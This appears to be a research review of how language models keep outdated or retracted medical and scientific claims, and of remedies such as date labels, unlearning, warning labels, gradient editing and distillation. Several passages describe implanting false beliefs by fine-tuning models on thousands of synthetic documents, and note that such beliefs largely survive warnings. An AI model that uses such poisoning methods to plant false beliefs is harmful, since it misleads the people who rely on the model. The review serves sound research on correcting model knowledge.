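Models keep up only partly. When a question names a medical guideline and its year, the better models usually give the current recommendation. But they choose the recommendation it replaced far more often than other wrong answers, and they do worse on recent guidelines than on older ones. Usually nobody has retracted the old advice, so the pages that repeat it stay in the training data without any sign that they are out of date.

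### How old advice piles up

Suppose that for 15 years, writers produce 100 web pages a year with one piece of advice. Then the experts change their minds, and for the next five years writers produce 200 pages a year with the new advice and none with the old. That makes 1,500 pages with the old advice and 1,000 with the new. The new advice is only 40% of the total, even though people now write it twice as often as they ever wrote the old. If nothing else on the pages tells the two apart, the training loss is lowest when the model gives the old advice 60% of the time.

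The new advice takes seven and a half years to appear on as many pages as the old advice, or ten years if 50 pages a year keep repeating the old advice.

Real collections can be further behind than this, because they pick up old pages again and again. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They checked which month's versions each open model predicted best, and called that month the model's *effective cutoff*. The training data of one model, RedPajama, included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model predicted the versions from mid-2019 best. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training data were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose newer snapshots still contain a lot of old text. The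 software that removes duplicates had missed many of them because they differed slightly.

Extra copies of a recent version can also keep a model current. The Pile, another training collection, included its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it had effective cutoffs close to that month. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on a version of the Pile without the extra copies had an earlier effective cutoff. Removing duplicates usually helps against repetition, but it can make a model more out of date if the duplicates were of the newest version.

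### Tests on medical findings that changed

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, built a test from the reviews of Cochrane, an organisation that assesses all the trials on a medical question and often updates its conclusions. A language model turned each of 16,501 review abstracts into a question and a verdict: supported, refuted or not enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of those. In 2011, for example, there was too little evidence to tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but a 2019 review found that they may help a little. Two annotators checked all 512 by hand.

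Eight models answered from memory. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 100 and penalize both wrong and missed verdicts. For questions whose verdicts had changed, Vladika and colleagues scored the same answers against both the current verdicts and the outdated ones.

| Model | All questions | Changed questions, current verdict | Changed questions, outdated verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.9 | 31.1 | 34.1 |
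| Mistral 24B | 45.7 | 33.7 | 33.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.8 | 32.2 | 33.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.3 | 34.1 | 26.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 37.9 | 33.2 | 29.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.7 | 26.0 | 30.8 |

Every model did better on the full set, which consists mostly of questions whose verdict never changed, than on the current verdicts of the changed questions. Vladika and colleagues conclude that all the models rely on outdated knowledge. That seems too strong, because guessing at random among the three verdicts would score about 33 on the changed questions against either the old or the current verdicts. It would also give the outdated verdict a third of the time, and the models gave it in 32% to 41% of their answers. The results are better evidence that models are unreliable on questions where the evidence has changed than that they prefer the old verdict. These questions may also be harder, since a verdict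 that changes was often a close call originally.

The most common change was from "not enough information" to a definite verdict. A model that rarely answers "not enough information" would therefore look more up to date than it is.

The scores by year fit the accumulation problem better. On the full set, the average score for every year after 2016 was lower than for any year before, although the models' training data ran into 2023. Vladika and colleagues also searched OLMo's training data for each review's title and found that older reviews appeared more often. The questions in newer reviews might simply be harder, but those reviews had both lower scores and fewer appearances in the training data.

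### Current and outdated guidelines

A later test distinguishes outdated answers from other mistakes. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses 721 multiple-choice questions about changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines. Each question has one option from the current guideline, one from an outdated version, two plausible options that match neither, and "I don't know".

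| Model | Current | Outdated | The two other wrong options together | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6% | 23.8% | 16.1% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% |

The remaining answers were invalid. GPT-5 chose the outdated recommendation about ten times as often as it chose each of the other two wrong options on average, so it had learned the old advice and sometimes gave it. But it chose the current recommendation more than four times as often as the outdated one. If the old version was more common in its training data, a model that followed the total number of times each version appeared there wouldn't do this.

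We don't know whether it was, since the developers of these models don't publish their data. The questions also made the task easier by naming the year of the current guideline, which a patient wouldn't usually do. The current option may sometimes have been easier to guess from its wording, too.

As in the Cochrane test, accuracy fell steadily for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in the training data because fewer people have had time to cite them.

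When the question instead asked what the older guideline had recommended, accuracy was only 25% to 54% of its level for the current guideline. These models tend to give the same answer whatever year they are asked about, so their errors don't simply come from defaulting to older guidance.

For each revised recommendation, Guan and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with the old version and with the new one, according to the latest guideline in each year from 2000 to 2026. A model that answers perfectly switches from the old version to the new one in the year of the revision. GPT-5 did this in 3.6% of cases. In another 12.7%, it accepted the new version and rejected the old one in every year, even in years before the revision. Most of the remaining cases counted as inconsistent. The standard is strict, because each case needs 54 answers and one wrong answer fails it, but the three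 smaller models never met it.

Tests can also go out of date. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training models on revised rules for cancer staging, the classification of how far a cancer has spread. On one set of questions about lung cancer, every updated model scored lower than the original because the answer key still followed the old rules.

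### When the new guideline is in the prompt

Giving a model the current guideline helps a lot. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* reports a test of GPT-4 a few days after the World Health Organization updated its guidelines on hepatitis B. The test used five cases in which the recommended treatment differs between the 2015 and 2024 guidelines. GPT-4's agreement with the new guidelines was 51% without the text and 91% with it.

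The task is harder when the model has to find the guideline itself. Guan and colleagues tested GPT-5 with each of two sets of biomedical search tools. One set raised its accuracy on current recommendations from 79.7% to 85.3%, and the other lowered it to 76.6%. In one failure they examined, the model had found the right guideline but had also retrieved web pages that conflicted with it.

Even when a model is given the new guideline text, it can update a recommendation incompletely. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions from the guideline histories that Guan and colleagues had assembled. They gave each model the old recommendation and passages from the new guideline, and asked for an updated recommendation. GPT-5 then judged whether the answer reflected the change,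 was clinically correct, and included every important part of the revision.

| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Included all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

Incomplete answers usually left out details, such as which patients a recommendation covers, rather than repeating the old advice. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers. An instruction to give the new evidence priority reduced this to 4.3% but barely changed how many answers were complete. The passages may also explain some omissions, since the models never saw the full updated recommendation that Zeng and colleagues used as the reference.

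But incomplete answers can be dangerous. Two doctors reviewed 300 of the answers and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were clinically wrong.

Qwen3-4B was most likely to keep outdated content when a revision changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation (10.7% of answers) and least likely when it added a new one (3.0%). This matters for evidential standing because a change of consensus often means that experts have become more or less sure of the same advice.

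### What a model can learn about time

A model has no direct record of when its training text was written. Developers usually publish a *training cutoff*, the date when they stopped collecting data, but the effective cutoff can differ by source. Cheng and colleagues found that the models they tested on New York Times articles matched their stated cutoffs, while several models were years behind on Wikipedia. Unlike news articles, which stay as first published, Wikipedia pages exist in many versions.

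A model's stated cutoff is most useful for judging what it knows about news. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates a model's cutoff from its answers about dated events. It finds that Grok-4 answers well about events up to late 2024, but that for later events its answers get much worse and it refuses many questions. Models' recall of medical guidelines doesn't drop sharply at a particular date like this, so a cutoff in 2025 doesn't mean a model will recall a guideline from 2023.

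Models pick up some sense of the current year from their training text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) infers which year models treat as current from the verb tenses they choose after phrases like "In 2022 there". For two OLMo 2 models, this year was 2022 or earlier after the main stage of pretraining, and 2023 or later after a second, shorter stage on different text. Simple counts of years and tenses in the two sets of text shifted in the same way. The models evidently learned a pattern linking years to tenses, but many of the pages that give outdated medical advice contain no year, so the pattern can't be applied to them.

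A model's activations also carry information about when in training it learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on facts about 16,000 famous people, each given a made-up name, in six stages with different people in each. A simple classifier could then tell from the activations, with more than 90% accuracy, whether a person came from the first stage or the last (chance is 50%). After further fine-tuning, the model's own answers about which of two stages a name came from were correct about 80% of the time. Thirty more passes through all the data in mixed order lowered the classifier's accuracy to about 63%, still above chance.

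This trace is an unreliable guide to which claims are newer, because training order isn't publication order. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so a page from 1998 can come after one from 2020. Repetition also affects the trace. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model again on an early stage, the people from that stage moved to the "most recent" end, and training on one stage for 15 passes instead of five moved its people in the same direction. If pretraining works similarly, a claim that appears in thousands of old pages could look recent just because it is repeated so often. The experiment included no contradictory facts, so it is unknown whether the trace affects which version of a claim a model gives.

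### Putting dates into training

The most direct remedy is to tell the model when each document was written. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) further trained Google's T5 model on news from 2010 to 2018, adding a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each piece of text. They trained another copy on the same news without the prefixes. They tested both on fill-in-the-blank statements about facts that change, such as which team a footballer plays for, and scored the answers from 0 to 100 by how much their words overlapped with the right answer.

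The 740-million-parameter version of T5 scored about 28.2 with dates and 26.6 without. Dates raised the score of the largest version, which has 11 billion parameters, from 28.4 to 30.5, but didn't help the smallest. The undated model often gave whichever answer was more prominent in the news. When asked for Theresa May's position in 2014, for example, it answered prime minister, but she was home secretary then. Part of the gain may have come from the test itself, because only the dated model received the year with each question.

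Dates also helped with updating. When Dhingra and colleagues added news from 2019, the undated model got worse on earlier years, while the dated one lost very little as long as its training data still included enough old news. The dated model needed only 10,000 extra training steps to match one trained from scratch for 300,000. This is encouraging for revised advice, since a model that links each claim to its year doesn't have to overwrite the old version to learn the new one. However, the label gives only the date of publication, and an article from 2020 may repeat advice from 1998.

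Developers can also adjust a model after pretraining. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, collected 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. LLaMA2, whose training data ran to September 2022, gave answers that fitted 2019 best. Its largest version scored as follows, again by word overlap:

| Method | Match with the answers for 2022 |
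|---|---|
| No adjustment | 17.2 |
| Year and five example questions in the prompt | 27.4 |
| Fine-tuning on answers for 2022 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the latest answer the model could recall | 25.7 |

The fine-tuned models did this without any date in the question. Zhao and colleagues tested them on facts from Wikipedia pages that weren't used in training. Fine-tuning a smaller model on answers from random years didn't have the same effect. So LLaMA2 must already have stored many recent answers that it wasn't giving. Fine-tuning it towards 2010 made it 2.8 times as good on that year's answers.

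A score of 27.9 is still low. The same model scored 55.4 when Zhao and colleagues accepted the answer for any year since 2000, which means many of its answers were right for some other year. LLaMA2 was also easier to adjust to answer as of 2019 than as of 2022, probably because its training data had less text about the most recent facts.

A more expensive approach is to pretrain on documents in order of their date. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes a series of small models, with a copy saved for each year from 1999 to 2024 and training continued from the previous year's copy. Nearly all of them beat the older models BERT and GPT-2 on two standard language tests. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes turning such models into assistants and testing whether later information leaked into their training by asking them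 to name American presidents from before and after their cutoff. *SciTBERT* (2026) applies a similar approach to science, with 13 models trained on papers, patents and web text up to the end of each year from 2013 to 2025.

These models are meant to exclude later knowledge, not old claims, so the training data for the 2025 version of SciTBERT still includes everything in the 2013 version's. But researchers could use such a series to measure how long a model's answer takes to change after the consensus reverses, and how common the new claim had to become first.

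Training a model on records in chronological order may make facts easier to replace. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) compares this with training on the same records in shuffled order. In one comparison, the chronologically trained model needed 53 steps to replace a fact and 38 to learn a new one, while the model trained on shuffled records needed 89 and 57. However, chronological training may also teach the model less about which claims belong to which year. When all the text in a stretch of training comes from about the same time, the year does little to help predict it. The year is much more informative when the text is shuffled.

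### Should the newest claim win?

Most of these methods treat the newest answer as the right one. This works well for office-holders. If one page names Janet Yellen as head of the Federal Reserve and a later one names Jerome Powell, both were correct when published, because the office-holder changed in between. Scientific advice, however, usually changes because of new evidence, while the underlying facts stay the same. For example, eating peanuts already protected infants from allergy in 1998, before the advice changed.

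New evidence adds to the old instead of cancelling it. Suppose existing trials make the odds 50 to 1 that a treatment works, and a small new study finds no benefit, with a likelihood ratio of 3 against the treatment. The odds fall to about 17 to 1 in favour. A model that always followed the newest study would tell patients that the treatment doesn't work, even though it would take four independent studies like this one to make that conclusion more likely than not.

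Following the newest version makes more sense when one document revises another. An updated Cochrane review normally includes both the earlier and later trials, so it deserves more weight than the version it replaces, even when its conclusions are less certain. A 2014 review found that probiotics prevent a serious bowel disease in premature babies and strongly supported a change in practice. The 2023 update rated the evidence as low to moderate in certainty and called for more large trials. In the test by Vladika and colleagues, Mistral 24B still answered "supported" and cited the 2014 review. Similarly, the date labels helped models choose between versions of EU laws because a legal correction replaces the earlier wording outright.

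A model therefore needs to learn a document's type as well as its date. Otherwise a 2026 blog post that repeats advice from 1998 would outrank a 2015 trial. Tests of updating don't always cover this. *ScienceMeter* (2025) measures whether a model can keep existing scientific claims, learn new ones and anticipate future ones, but its new claims are so detailed that they seldom contradict earlier papers. The paper also acknowledges that science doesn't advance along a single line.

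When a new study contradicts older work, a model has to judge how strong the evidence is on each side, and there is little sign that models can do this from memory. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 open models to grade the evidence behind clinical claims on a four-level scale, and their answers were no better than chance. A simple classifier using the models' activations did better, typically scoring 71.8 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. However, it relied largely on the wording of the claims, so it would probably overrate a weak new study worded like a strong one, and it did not generalize to other medical topics or grading systems.

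## Can training teach a model that a claim has been withdrawn?

Training can teach a model to treat a claim as false, at least in small experiments, but putting a warning next to the claim in the training text usually isn't enough. Training the model on answers that reject the claim has worked much better, and so has altering the weight changes that a document causes. Researchers have tried these two approaches mostly on invented or long-debunked claims. Nobody seems to have trained a model on real retraction notices and then checked whether it treats the papers as withdrawn.

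### Deleting retracted papers

The simplest option is to delete retracted papers before training. But as Gracia's results show, later papers that cite them would stay in the training data, and a model could still learn the retracted findings from those.

Experiments on offensive text show another drawback of deletion. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo 1B, a small open model whose developers had filtered toxic text out of its training data. The version with no added toxic text produced the least toxic output but was the worst at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. Adding toxic sentences from Reddit improved this ability, but adding harmless ones didn't. Exposure probably matters even more for retractions. A model might learn to recognise insults in general from a few examples, but it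 can't work out from a well-written abstract that a journal withdrew the paper.

### Unlearning a claim

If a journal retracts a paper after a model has trained on it, the developer can try to remove the paper's claims from the model's weights, a process called *machine unlearning*. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tried this with real retractions. They found 91 papers in the training dataset Dolma that journals had since retracted, and used a language model to extract 141 claims from them. They generated multiple-choice, true-or-false and similar questions about each claim and checked them against a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's answers.

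They divided the questions into two sets and used only one set for unlearning. If the claim itself is gone, the model should do badly on both. One method, *gradient difference*, makes the old answers less probable while training the model to keep its answers to other questions. Another, *negative preference optimisation*, treats the old answers as examples of what not to say. These are the percentages of correct answers when they unlearned with the first set:

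| Model and method | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | Questions on related papers | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, before | 88% | 85% | 87% | 59% |
| OLMo, gradient difference | 45% | 78% | 86% | 59% |
| Llama, before | 85% | 76% | 84% | 65% |
| Llama, gradient difference | 68% | 75% | 85% | 65% |
| Llama, negative preference optimisation | 33% | 13% | 66% | 51% |

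Gradient difference mostly suppressed the answers to particular questions and left the claims in place. Paul and colleagues describe this as the general pattern, but their results vary. When they used the second set for unlearning instead, OLMo's score on the first set also fell, from 88% to 55%. Negative preference optimisation lowered Llama's scores on both sets but also did a lot of damage elsewhere. Llama's score of 13% is lower than guessing should give on questions with only a few possible answers, so the model probably learned to avoid the right answers rather than forgetting the claims.

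Even perfect unlearning would leave the model unable to warn a user who asked about the retracted paper, and it might also remove a claim that is still well supported.

Developers can also train a model on the papers that replaced the old ones, but this is unreliable too. In *ScienceMeter*, a model updated with the best of five methods kept 85.9% of its existing scientific knowledge and learned 71.7% of the new claims.

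### Adding a warning to the document

An alternative to deleting a paper is to keep it and add a warning label. Labels worked very well when Gracia put them in a prompt, so one might expect them to work in training too.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this as part of a larger study of how to implant false claims in a model. The 24 claims included false news reports, subtle technical errors (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane) and egregious errors (gravity follows an inverse cube law). For each claim, the researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model then generated 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

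They count a model as believing a claim if it states the claim in its answers, applies it to related tasks and sticks to it when challenged. By this standard, the fine-tuned models believed most of the claims. The models usually kept these beliefs even when told that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. A Qwen model trained to say that cakes bake best at 450°F noted in its reasoning that 350°F is common advice, but still chose 450°F.

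Slocum and colleagues then put a disclaimer at the top of every training document. The short version stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The longer version also identified which parts were false. Both reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. A more eye-catching label, which called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily picked out the disclaimer, so they could interpret the warning, but training on the documents still changed their answers.

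This is a problem for scientific corrections, because retracted and superseded claims are usually plausible. The old advice on peanuts, for example, is much closer in plausibility to the claim about Roman concrete than to the one about gravity.

Real notices may also contain less information than these disclaimers. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) describes 6,018 withdrawn preprints whose authors had reported critical errors. A language model classified only 2,190 of the authors' comments (36%) as clearly specifying the error. Other authors wrote only that their paper contained mistakes. Journals' notices may be more informative, but a model can't learn what was wrong with a paper from a notice that doesn't explain it.

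### Negation neglect

*Negation neglect* is a model's tendency to absorb claims as true when it is fine-tuned on documents marked as false. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, credits the name to Harry Mayne and colleagues and measures the effect in Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model. One set of about 10,000 documents describes the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Another is about an invented dentist in Portland, a third covers 24 invented novelists, and a fourth covers a mix of 50 other invented subjects.

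Penman trained some models on these documents with strongly worded warnings before and after the text, and others on the same documents without warnings. On average over the four sets, models trained with the warnings treated the claims as false in about 9% of their answers, compared with 15% for models trained without them. There is no sign that the warnings helped, but the difference doesn't show that they did harm, because the results without warnings for the dentist varied a lot between runs. For the Sheeran claim, the figure was 22% in both cases, although Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that warnings should have some benefit for a claim this outlandish.

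The training loss may explain this. Several hundred words after the warning still describe Sheeran's victory, and training makes those words more probable. A model can predict them by learning that Sheeran won the race, or by learning that documents with this kind of warning describe him as winning. Both fit the training text about equally well, because the victory never appears without a warning. The difference would show up only when someone asks about the race with no warning in the prompt, and the training text has no examples of that.

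Penman reports an earlier finding that a model can reach a solution consistent with the warnings, but that the solution is unstable and further training eventually moves the model away from it. Penman also suggests that the warning may be too short relative to the rest of the document.

Another of Slocum and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. They trained models on conversations that began with an instruction saying that a set of claims was false and telling the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction and asked about the claims, the models no longer gave them as true. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training had changed how the models role-play instead of how they normally answer. The same instruction at the top of ordinary documents weakened belief but didn't prevent it for every claim. Such an instruction can only stop a model from learning a new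 falsehood, so a model that had already learned a retracted claim would still have it.

### Editing the gradient

Penman's own method, called Goggles, leaves the warning out and changes how the model learns from the document. It works on an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that developers can train while the original model stays fixed. In ordinary fine-tuning, the program computes the gradient of the loss and uses it to update the adapter. Goggles adds a correction to the gradient first:

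new adapter = Adam(old adapter, g + r),

where Adam is a standard rule for turning gradients into weight changes, g is the ordinary gradient and r is the correction. A small network attached to each part of the adapter calculates r. For every token, it uses the numbers entering that part of the model, the gradient at its output, and what the adapter already contributes there. Once training is over, the developer can remove these networks and keep an ordinary adapter.

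The networks have to learn what correction to make. Penman trained them by repeating four steps:

1. The original model answers questions about a document as if from memory, with a prompt telling it that the document is fiction and what the real facts are. For example, it describes an invented polymer but adds that neither the polymer nor its inventor exists. This model is the teacher.
2. A student, which is the same model with a fresh adapter, trains on the documents for 20 steps. It gets no warning, but Goggles corrects every gradient.
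3. The program compares the student's answers with the teacher's. It also compares the student's answers to unrelated questions with those of the original model.
4. The program works out how the corrections in a few of the steps affected these comparisons, and adjusts the Goggles networks to improve them.

The loss for training Goggles is

loss = D(student ‖ teacher, on questions about the claim) + D(student ‖ original model, on unrelated questions),

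where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of mismatch that Schuster and colleagues used to reduce repetition bias. Its first part teaches Goggles to make the student treat the document as fiction, and its second part discourages changes to everything else. The training used documents about roughly 4,000 generated subjects, and four larger sets from the earlier work on negation neglect. Penman gradually lengthened the student's training to as many as 300 steps, because Goggles trained only on short runs later damaged models in long ones.

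After this, Penman froze Goggles and used it on documents it had never processed. A second version taught models to attribute the documents to a test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, instead of calling them fiction. The table gives the share of answers that treated the claims as false:

| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without warnings | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
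| Documents with warnings | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Goggles, fiction | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Goggles, Redwood test | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| Distillation | 95% | 100% | not tested | not tested |

Penman's headline figure for Goggles is about 91%, close to the average over both versions. The fiction version alone averages 88%. Both figures are a very large improvement over warnings. Goggles did little harm to the model's other abilities. The Sheeran model scored 70% on TruthfulQA, the same as the original model, and knowledge of real facts related to the invented subjects changed little.

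The Redwood version is the closest of these methods to teaching a model about a retraction, because it gives a reason for rejecting the claim. The trained model gave that reason in 79% of the answers that rejected the dentist's existence, but in only 10% of those that rejected Sheeran's victory. It mentioned Redwood mainly when asked whether something was real, and never on neutral questions. A chatbot that did the same with retractions would mention one when a user asked about the paper's findings, but not in an unrelated conversation.

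### How far the results for Goggles go

Penman describes the effect as persisting under continued training that pushes the model back towards the claim. In the Sheeran and dentist runs, it lasted for 656 steps, with the planted documents making up half of the text. But Goggles was correcting the gradients from those documents throughout, so these runs don't show what would happen if a model later trained on the same claim without Goggles.

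That matters for retractions because the retracted paper is usually one of several documents that make the claim. A developer could find the paper in a database and send it through Goggles, but would probably miss a later article that repeats the finding without citing it. The model would then learn the claim from that article in the usual way. In Penman's experiments, Goggles processed all the planted documents.

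Training Goggles took about 190 hours of computing time on high-end graphics chips, and a developer would have to repeat this for each model and each kind of label. Goggles was tested on only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and only with adapters rather than full training. It also stops working if the later training changes the weights in smaller steps than Goggles was trained with, which could be a problem in practice.

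"Fiction" is also the wrong label for most retracted papers. Someone did publish the paper, and its claim may still be true. A good answer would reflect what the remaining evidence supports. For claims about real subjects, Penman's teacher had the corresponding real fact in its prompt. But for a retracted drug trial, somebody would have to write a summary of the remaining evidence, which might not support a clear answer.

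### The simpler alternative

The *distillation* in the table worked about as well as Goggles on the Sheeran claim and better on the dentist. It trains the student on the documents while training it to match the teacher's answers to questions about them. It needs no correction network, but somebody has to produce new questions and teacher answers for every subject. Penman skipped the novelists and mixed subjects because their 74 subjects would have needed about 1,000 questions.

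For retractions, the effort may be worthwhile. Gracia estimated that peS2o contains roughly 12,200 retracted papers. Ten questions for each would come to about 122,000, which a language model could write from the papers and their retraction notices. It would be harder to check that the teacher's answers gave the right reason for each retraction and didn't call a claim false just because a journal had withdrawn the paper. Nobody has tried this on retracted papers, and distilling thousands of corrections at once might work less well than distilling one.

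### Learning from a claim without learning to repeat it

Wang and colleagues take a different approach, which they call SLUNG. The model still processes the risky passages, but training doesn't make it more likely to write them. The loss for an ordinary token is −log p, as usual, where p is the probability that the model gave it. For a token marked as risky, they tried two alternatives:

- *Masking* sets the loss to zero, so the program doesn't train the model to predict that token.
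- *Unlikelihood* sets the loss to −log(1 − p), which penalises the model for giving the token a high probability. With natural logarithms, the loss is 2.3 if p is 0.9 and 0.1 if p is 0.1.

The ordinary tokens after the risky passage still have the usual loss, and the model can use the passage to predict them. Training therefore encourages the model to process the passage properly without teaching it to produce the passage.

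In the tests on toxic text, both versions recognised toxic comments better than a model trained on the same text in the ordinary way, and wrote much less toxic text. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 1B on facts about invented authors, marking only the authors' names as risky:

| Training method | Answers containing an author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
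| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masking | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model often copied names from the questions. The SLUNG models rarely used the names, but they still learned many of the facts about the people.

A developer could apply this to a retracted paper by masking its claims and training normally on the retraction notice that follows them. The model would then have to use the claims to predict the notice, without learning to state them as facts. This is only a proposal, because Wang and colleagues did not test false or retracted claims. Their second experiment also suggests that masking only the retracted finding might not be enough. If the paper's discussion section recommends a treatment because of that finding, the model could still learn that the treatment works. Masking the whole paper would avoid this, but would not solve the problem of later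 papers.

### Training on labelled falsehoods

Another option is to train the model directly to reject false claims. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) collected 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science from fact-checkers and paired each with a correction. They mixed these with 30,609 ordinary questions and answers and fine-tuned four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The average rejection rate on 200 false claims that weren't in the training data rose from 45.8% to 76.0%, and the average TruthfulQA score rose from 40.1% to 52.5%.

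They also varied the share of false claims in the training data for one model, Mistral-7B:

| Share of false claims | False claims rejected | TruthfulQA | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 42.3% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 64.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 79.0% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 83.5% | 57.2% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 85.0% | 56.8% | 55.2% |

This is compatible with negation neglect, although both involve labeled falsehoods, because the model learns to produce different text in each case. In the experiments on warnings, it learned to write the false document. Here it learns to reject or correct a false claim, much as the distilled student learns the teacher's answers.

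The rejection rates are hard to interpret, though, because Raza and colleagues don't report how often the models also rejected true claims. A model that learned to reject anything resembling the claims fact-checkers examine would score well. They acknowledge that models might refuse legitimate questions, but leave this to later work. The higher TruthfulQA scores are somewhat reassuring, although "no" is often the right answer on that benchmark too.

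The method also isn't designed for claims like those in retracted papers. Raza and colleagues argue that misinformation has recognisable linguistic features, such as emotional exaggeration and vague appeals to "some experts", and that models should learn to spot them. A model they trained only on health claims rejected 84.2% of new false claims about health, 68.5% of those about science and 61.8% of those about politics, so it may have learned something that applies across topics. But a retracted paper in a good journal has few of these features. For retractions, the pairs of claims and corrections are probably the useful part of the method, and a developer would need a pair for each claim.

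### Training on real retractions

Other researchers have trained models on real retracted papers, but for a different purpose. *Pub-Guard-LLM* (2025) presents a language model fine-tuned to flag suspicious biomedical papers, along with a benchmark of more than 11,000 real articles. Fletcher and Stevenson combined Retraction Watch's records with details from OpenAlex, paired retracted papers with unretracted ones from the same period, and trained programs to predict which papers had been retracted.

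These systems estimate whether a paper looks like one a journal might retract. That could help editors but is a poor substitute for learning that a journal did retract a particular paper. A sound paper with features common among retracted ones would get an unfair warning, just as the chatbots that Metze and colleagues tested wrongly flagged some of Joachim Boldt's valid papers. An unusual paper with invented data might get no warning.

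The unlearning experiment by Paul and colleagues comes closest to testing whether training can withdraw real claims, but it trained models to stop giving the old answers, not to report the retraction. They note that their set of retracted papers was small and that they tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Is fine-tuning a fair test of warnings?

The evidence that warnings fail comes from fine-tuning a finished model on thousands of documents about one claim. In pretraining, a retracted claim is a tiny part of text that covers many other subjects and may include documents that contradict the claim. Warnings that fail in fine-tuning might therefore work in pretraining.

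Narrow fine-tuning can make a model bring up the subject of its training where it isn't relevant. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false account of how American regulators approved Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When asked for advice on choosing a career in healthcare policy, the model mentioned Relyvrio. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such training leaves traces in a model's activations, and that measures to reduce them can also change how far the model accepts the false claim. Slocum and colleagues, however, made their models mention the claims less often, without much loss of belief, by mixing in ordinary web pages and masking a short tag at the start of each document. They used that mixture in their main experiments, and half of the text in Penman's longer runs was also ordinary. Warnings can therefore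 fail even when the claim isn't the only subject of the training.

Slocum and colleagues also found that larger models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, believed the implanted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones, so we shouldn't assume that larger models will resist false documents by themselves. But the documents in that comparison had no warnings, so it doesn't show whether larger models make better use of warnings.

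The number of documents is a bigger difference. Models typically came to believe a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Few retracted claims appear that often, since many retracted papers get hardly any later citations. A notorious claim, such as the supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism, may appear in thousands of documents, but many of them also correct it, whereas the training documents all asserted the same claim under similar warnings.

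The experiments gave warnings a better chance of working than real text would, because every document had one, while later citations of retracted papers rarely mention the retraction. But the warnings were also less likely to work than in real text because nothing else in the new text contradicted the claims. Models did learn to discount an unreliable source tag when other training text showed that its definitions were wrong. The web has plenty of text that treats retracted papers as discredited, and a model might learn from it what "retracted" implies about a paper's claims.

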